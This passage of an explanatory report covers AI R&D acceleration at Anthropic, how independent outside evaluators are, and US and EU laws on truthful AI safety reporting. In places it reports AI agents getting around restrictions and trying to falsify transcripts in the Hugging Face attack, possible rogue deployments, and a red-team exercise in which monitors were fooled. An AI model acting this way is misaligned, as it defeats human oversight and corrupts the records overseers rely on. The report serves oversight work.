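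The internal data included three stronger, unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Their scores explain why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card. They also make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. As Zvi points out, one could argue this with only the public models.

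However, the estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making the later improvement look too large, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

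The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Naam, who used internal data from OpenAI and Google to criticize benchmarks, complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI has.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

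The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR called it substantially uncertain, and the public version omits most of the reasoning behind it. Still, METR's researchers apparently weren't seeking this result. Zvi writes that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

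### Had AI doubled the pace?

Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, so METR's 1.9 can't be compared with it directly. Let r be the new pace as a multiple of the old one, and s the share of the increase that is due to AI. The pace that AI alone would have produced is:

AI-caused pace = 1 + s(r − 1)

With METR's central figures, this is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which is below 2. The next table keeps the share at 80% and changes the total.

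| Total pace | AI-caused pace |
|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.3 |
| 1.5 (lower end of the interval) | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.7 |
| 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 2.8 (upper end of the interval) | 2.4 |

If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the total pace would have to be at least 2.25 times the old one for AI to have doubled it, and 2.25 is well inside METR's interval. If the total pace were 2.8 times the old one, AI would need to account for only 56% of the increase.

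The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's framework compares the current pace with the pace before AI assistance, but METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when employees were already using AI. If AI was responsible for 14% of progress during that period, the pace without AI would have been 0.86 times the baseline. The central estimate of 1.72 would then imply an AI-caused speedup of 1.72/0.86 = 2, enough to reach the threshold.

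The two figures also cover different dates. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% describes the acceleration in October 2026, after AI's share had grown. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so the AI-caused pace could have been below 1.7 early in that period and above it by the end. Because the study includes models that finished training after July, it can't by itself show that Anthropic's August statement was wrong. The private version of the August report is better evidence on that point.

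Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, concluded from her colleagues' study and Anthropic's framework that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. The central estimate supports that conclusion only if AI was already helping noticeably in 2024 and 2025. "Not yet" was also too firm, and METR's own word, "plausible", fits the published evidence best.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

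McCandlish also defended the redactions. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

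This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but a weaker one for hiding broad results, such as how strongly each kind of evidence suggested that AI was the cause. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. An expert who saw all the evidence might therefore be less certain than the public summary suggests.

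The redactions affect METR's forecast most. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in its final view. Because much of that analysis is redacted, outsiders can't judge whether METR overlooked something.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its safety framework and new steps to strengthen safety and security. To answer the threshold question, that analysis would need to include a range for the speed-up caused by AI and how much AI had already contributed during the baseline period.

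## How independent outside evaluators are

METR found faults in Anthropic's safety reports that no reader of the public versions could have found. But outside evaluators make mistakes too, and they usually need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. If a developer chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator sees and edits what it publishes, the evaluator's report may be little better than the developer's own.

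### The terms that matter

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees can lose income by writing a harsh report. METR is a nonprofit supported by donors, so it faces less of this risk, but a developer can still deny it access next time. Limited access also restricts what an evaluator can find, especially about models used only inside the company.

The developer may also be able to veto the evaluator's report or redact parts of it, and the evaluator may not be free to tell readers that something is missing. If the developer can withdraw from the evaluation at any time, it can see how the work is going before deciding whether the public will hear about it.

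Reports have seldom stated the terms on which evaluators worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard summary covering who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. The paper also scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. The average was 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how evaluators were chosen and paid.

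Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information about how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Many of these came from developers that had tested their own models, so readers can guess who paid. But the seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also scored zero on this item. The scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator with a zero may still have been fully independent.

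### Four arrangements compared

The table covers four arrangements from 2025 and 2026. Dashes mark missing information.

| Term | OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other (August 2025) | METR's Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026) | METR and Redwood inside OpenAI (July–August 2026) | METR inside Anthropic (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and equipment | Each company used its own staff | METR has support from donors | OpenAI supplied the devices | Anthropic supplies laptops and office space |
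| Access | Public models, with some safety filters relaxed | The best internal models, their raw chains of thought and non-public information | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see, with some exceptions |
| Developer's control over the text | Each company saw the other's results before release | No veto; each company could redact its own non-public information | OpenAI could redact a broad public summary | No veto; Anthropic can make narrow redactions |
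| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | — | Yes, but METR noted only those it judged highly relevant | No | Yes, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| Can the developer withdraw? | — | Yes, without the public knowing | — | — |

### Rivals as testers

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. A competitor has the skill to do this and doesn't risk losing a fee by reporting problems. It might want to make its rival look bad, but each company knew the other was about to publish results too, which may have made both more careful or just milder in their criticism.

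The results Anthropic and OpenAI published after testing each other's models don't suggest much hostility. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave detailed help to simulated users who asked about making bombs or planning attacks. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions on tests for made-up facts.

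The tests had biases that could arise without either company intending them. OpenAI had developed some of its test conversations by looking for weaknesses in its own models, so those conversations could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 to score every model, including itself. The scorer usually had no information identifying the model it was grading, but it could still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude performed about as well as o3 only after the researchers accounted for the automated grader's mistakes.

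Each company accessed the other's models through the developer API. Anthropic couldn't run tests that required OpenAI's private reasoning text, whereas OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning at length. Neither could check the other's claims about its internal models. By the time the results came out on August 27, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which neither report covered.

Commercial disputes can also interfere with outside evaluation. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that its use was normal for the industry. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety evaluations, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. But while access depends on such promises, the company being tested decides what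 counts as a safety evaluation.

### What METR left out of its Frontier Risk Report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it highly robust.

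METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public information to release, and then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits to correct details or add information in response to their comments.

METR also listed ways in which the companies had influenced the work. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left without the public knowing. For example, if ten companies joined a study, four had serious problems, and two of those four left after seeing what it was likely to find, the public report would cover eight companies, two of them with serious problems. Readers would think that 25% of the group had such problems when the true figure was 40%. Nothing suggests that a company left METR's study, but the terms were meant to keep any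 such exit from the public. METR could prevent secret exits next time by announcing the participants at the start.

METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good editing, but it creates a bias if equally weak flattering claims stay in. Anthropic's staff survey had a similar bias because the company followed up only the alarming answers. METR does not say whether it held flattering and unflattering claims to the same standard. The omissions probably matter little to the overall finding, since METR considered them peripheral, but readers cannot check this for themselves.

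METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies and let them anonymize information about themselves. This may have been necessary to get four competitors into one study, but it also meant that a company with poor monitoring faced little public pressure to catch up with the others.

METR said openly that it needs good working relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly promised to let outside evaluators in, and they would have been embarrassed if no respected evaluator had accepted their terms.

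### Working inside the companies

OpenAI's terms were stricter when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11, 2026. CNA reports that the researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They found flaws in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood verified the fixes.

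The pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. That is fair for a security test, because a detailed list of weaknesses could help someone exploit them. It is harder to justify stopping the researchers from disclosing that OpenAI had redacted something. During some of the same weeks, the same evaluators, METR and Redwood, were investigating the Hugging Face attack under an agreement with OpenAI that let them note important redactions.

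Developers can also influence a report through edits that, unlike redactions, leave no visible gaps in the text. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack, though the researchers said that its main findings stayed the same.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites two unnamed people who said that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the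 full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

On October 15 Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. CNA reports that six METR employees have laptops, office space and access to internal systems, and can publish without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The six still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Public criticism may have contributed to the change, but one of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position had already begun to change by October 8, before Reuters published its story.

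METR is the only evaluator with these rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval; the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

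SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the expertise in these weapons that METR lacks, but it is in the lowest tier and can't publish without Anthropic's consent, even though this is one of the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic says it needs time to build a relationship with new evaluators and will consider giving SecureBio more rights after this review. That is understandable, but it gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic.

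Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The access may be similar, but a bank doesn't choose its regulator or negotiate what the inspectors may publish. People who work in a company's offices for months can also come to see problems the way its staff do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between audit jobs and the industry, in either direction. This would at least keep evaluators from reviewing a company while hoping to join it right afterward.

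Access of this kind is still worth having, because it can reveal things about a developer's monitors that evaluators could not learn from a document. In an earlier exercise, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a model trying to evade its monitors. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

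Evaluators with inside access still can't be sure that a company has been honest. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and thought the top two weren't yet feasible.

### An experiment with factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on how an auditor's terms of hire affect its findings comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that were likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. The auditor visited three times a year to measure emissions.

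The system already had safeguards. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

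- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

Late in the second year, the researchers compared the auditors' readings with repeat readings taken at plants under both systems. These percentages follow from the researchers' estimates.

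| Readings within the legal limit | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Difference: false reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the existing system, auditors also tended to report that plants had only just complied, a result that attracts less attention than a suspiciously good one. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

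Pollution was also lower at plants in the reformed system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest readings, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so better auditors joining the reform can't explain the results. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes.

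### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat results are a good reason to look at an evaluator's contract as well as its reputation. The same audit firms reported different results when their incentives changed, even though the system already had rules against cheating. METR's staff may be entirely sincere, but a system that depends on their sincerity is fragile.

AI evaluators could fairly easily adopt repeat checks by letting a second team rerun a random fifth of their tests, chosen only after the first team has submitted its results. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and someone repeats a random 20% of all readings, the chance of rechecking at least one false reading is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A single large review gives the second team fewer chances to notice a general bias, so it would need to check individual findings as well as the overall conclusion.

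Paying evaluators to agree with each other is riskier in AI than in pollution testing. The engineers in Gujarat could measure emissions from the same chimney with the same method a few days later. Two experts who disagree about whether a model could escape human control have no comparable test. If their pay depended on agreeing, they might both give the conventional answer. Rewards for accuracy make more sense for narrow questions, such as whether a model can complete a particular task.

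METR doesn't depend on audit fees, so it has mostly avoided the problem that the central fund solved in Gujarat. But it could lose access to developers' models. To protect an evaluator's access, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator and guarantee that it could return after a critical report. This would probably require a law. Random assignment also works better with many qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 34 audit firms took part in the second year, whereas few organizations can test the most advanced AI models.

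The regulator's power to penalize plants also mattered. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of the plants in the study. Honest audits gave plants a reason to clean up because bad results could be expensive. An honest AI report may change much less if none of its readers can penalize the company or stop its work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest steps that don't require random assignment. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

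### How much evidence to publish

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that the current focus on verifying companies' safety claims is premature, because their claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She wants evaluators to produce more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the findings meant.

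Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one.

She works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but wrote in a personal capacity. Her own work also shows how hard full transparency is. The investigators published a long account of their methods, but not their code or the prompts they gave to the AI system that helped analyze the transcripts. Earlier, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist about the assumptions behind its 2025 sabotage report.

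Developers worry that evaluators could take valuable secrets to a competitor, even unintentionally. Reuters reports that the safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and stopping people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But employees may be less candid with a company observer in the room, which is one reason METR has asked for private interviews. And if the restriction on working at two companies applied to whole organizations, it could prevent studies like the Frontier Risk Report, which compared information from four companies.

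Secrecy can also protect the public, for example by keeping security flaws from thieves. Cotra wants rivals to copy one another's safety methods. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, defending the redactions in METR's October study, feared that rivals would copy methods for speeding up research. Both can be right, but some evidence reveals both kinds of method. For example, a record of what agents do inside a company may show how well staff supervise them and how much work the agents get done.

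Brundage and colleagues think many details should stay confidential, and that auditors should examine them and publish a conclusion. Financial auditors work in a similar way, but they have accounting standards to apply. Without such standards, readers of a short conclusion mostly learn what the auditor thinks. Cotra's case is therefore strongest for questions such as loss of control, where competent people can look at the same evidence and disagree. It is weaker for narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether a company has fixed a known security flaw.

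When evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator could read the unredacted report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions change its meaning. The developer would have to trust one more group with its secrets, but readers would no longer depend on a single evaluator that hopes to work with the developer again.

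## Legal duties to report truthfully

Outside evaluators can criticize a company that misleads them, but only governments can fine it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now made some safety reports compulsory and some misleading statements illegal. Older laws that protect consumers and investors also apply to AI companies.

### California's reporting law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties and all its fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

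AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change to the framework. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

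"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

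SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, but exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The ban therefore covers lies and true statements that mislead because of what the company deliberately left out, but not honest errors made despite reasonable care. Overconfidence is harder to judge because a court would have to decide how much certainty the evidence justified.

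The law allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons permit, and keep the redacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the stated reason was true.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation. One draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an earlier analysis by the same committee, but the final law does not require them.

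### Most of the 2026 incidents may not count

California's reporting deadline of 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, applies only to a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

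The attack on Hugging Face could fit only the fourth kind. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and some tried to falsify transcripts, so a prosecutor could argue that the attack qualifies. But the law excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could respond that the attack began in a hacking test, and the prosecutor could reply that the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Anthropic's 20 unfinished visa applications almost certainly don't qualify. Under the law, most disclosures of the 2026 incidents would therefore have been voluntary.

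Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may learn little about it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but the information in it must be anonymized and aggregated.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, closely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by postponing a formal conclusion. By contrast, the 30 days in Anthropic's own policy on risky internal models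 start only when the company makes a determination.

The amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. It also changed the rule on false statements. The original act prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions, according to the National Law Review. The new version doesn't mention omissions, but prosecutors no longer have to show that the company knew its statement was false. Violations may be easier to prove under the new version, even without the mention of omissions, since a statement can mislead by leaving something out.

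Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its 72-hour deadline and fines match New York's. From 2028 it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to check compliance with the whole section on frameworks and transparency, including the ban on misleading statements. It gives them access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, so an auditor could ask for the test results behind a system card. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

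The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting factories in Gujarat did before the state's reform. Illinois bars the two from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The act also lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

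### California's new rules for auditors

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but SB 813 does not require developers to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, provided the fees don't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under these standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

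According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that people and organizations that offer AI audits must register. The two laws may help companies find competent auditors for Illinois, but on their own they will mainly affect companies that already want an audit.

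### Employees who report a false statement

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report is false. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior, or use a contract to stop them. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's reporting rules. A tester who reports a misleading system card therefore doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

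Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. An officer accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report about it. This would let a warning reach directors and officers without passing through the four layers of management where it might otherwise get lost.

If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. These protections don't cover talking to a newspaper, which is how the public heard about OpenAI's shortened tests.

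Similar rules take effect in Illinois in January 2027, a year before its audits begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's original act also banned retaliation, but the amended act has no section on whistleblowers. Staff there must rely on the state's general labor law, which protects workers who report lawbreaking or a substantial danger to the public.

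### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. When the Illinois law was signed in July 2026, WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported a complaint that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar. On November 30, OpenAI was still calling for binding rules.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order, using Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

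For now, the three states have created what Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls "essentially a national framework". All three let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict, but Illinois accepts only a federal rule that also requires outside audits.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American cutoff. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent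 experts, and fine the developer. In July 2026, the EU delayed rules on high-risk uses of AI, but the delay does not affect these powers.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the act. Signatories give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples make it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples, although five are too few to reveal a rare failure. Signatories need to publish only summaries of these reports, and only where the summaries help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

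| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Compulsory annual audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

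The smallest company that California can fine has $500 million in annual revenue, and the state's maximum fine of $1 million is less than one day of that revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be at least $15 million. The European Commission can also fine a developer that deliberately or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

### Customers and investors

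The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. In 2016 it sued Volkswagen for advertising its diesel cars as clean.

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation doesn't show that anyone broke the law. But the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, whereas METR sees such documents only by invitation. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can get an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates the order. States also have their own consumer laws, and New York expanded its attorney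 general's powers over deceptive practices in 2026, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026).

The main federal antifraud rule for securities prohibits a company from making materially false statements to investors, or omitting facts they need in order not to be misled by what it did say. Investors must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, except when the material error is in a prospectus, where the company is liable even for innocent mistakes. Anthropic therefore has strong reasons to be careful about the 93 pages of risks in its prospectus.

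The antifraud rule also applies to private companies that sell shares, but a listed company has many more investors who might sue. A system card can fall under the rule if investors could be expected to rely on it. Calling a safety claim an opinion isn't a complete defense. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis.

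Nobody can take a company to court for ignoring the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If a company falsely told customers or investors that it was following the accord, that claim could itself be illegal.

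### A system card that omits a failed test

Suppose that a listed company with annual revenue of $10 billion tests whether its new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The model stays below the company's limit on one test and exceeds it on another. The system card reports only the first test and calls the risk of catastrophe low. (The company is invented.)

| Law | Who might find the missing result | Possible penalty |
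|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | An employee who tells the authorities | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | An employee or, from 2028, the auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, by requesting records or testing the model | Up to $300 million |
| Consumer protection | The FTC or a state attorney general, by demanding documents | An FTC order, with fines for breaking it; state penalties vary |
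| Securities law | Investors' lawyers or the Securities and Exchange Commission | Investors' losses, plus government fines |
| White House accord | The external auditor | None |

The California case is easiest to prove if the company's framework requires both tests, because the system card must then summarize both results. If the framework didn't require the second test, the attorney general would have to argue that the word "low" was misleading without the second result. The company might reply that it thought the second test was faulty. That defense would be good if staff had recorded the fault at the time and held the first test to the same standard, but poor if they looked for faults only after seeing the bad result.

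Investors could recover more than any state could. If they bought 100 million shares while the result was secret, and the price fell by $5 because it came out, they would have lost $500 million. They would have to prove that the omission caused the fall, which is difficult because share prices move for many reasons.

The state AI laws would not cover a less dramatic failure. If the company had left out the test in which its coding agent stole passwords, the omission would probably not concern catastrophic risk as those laws define it. Customers and investors might still have a legal claim.

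### Does liability discourage testing?

The main objection to these laws is that they penalize companies for knowing about problems, which discourages testing and written records. A company that never runs the second virus test has no bad result to hide, and one that discusses the result only aloud leaves prosecutors less evidence.

Suppose that the model has a 20% chance of failing the test, and that an honest report of failure would delay the launch at a cost of $50 million. Testing and reporting then costs $10 million on average. If the company instead tests and hides any failure, and has a 50% chance of being caught, the average cost is:

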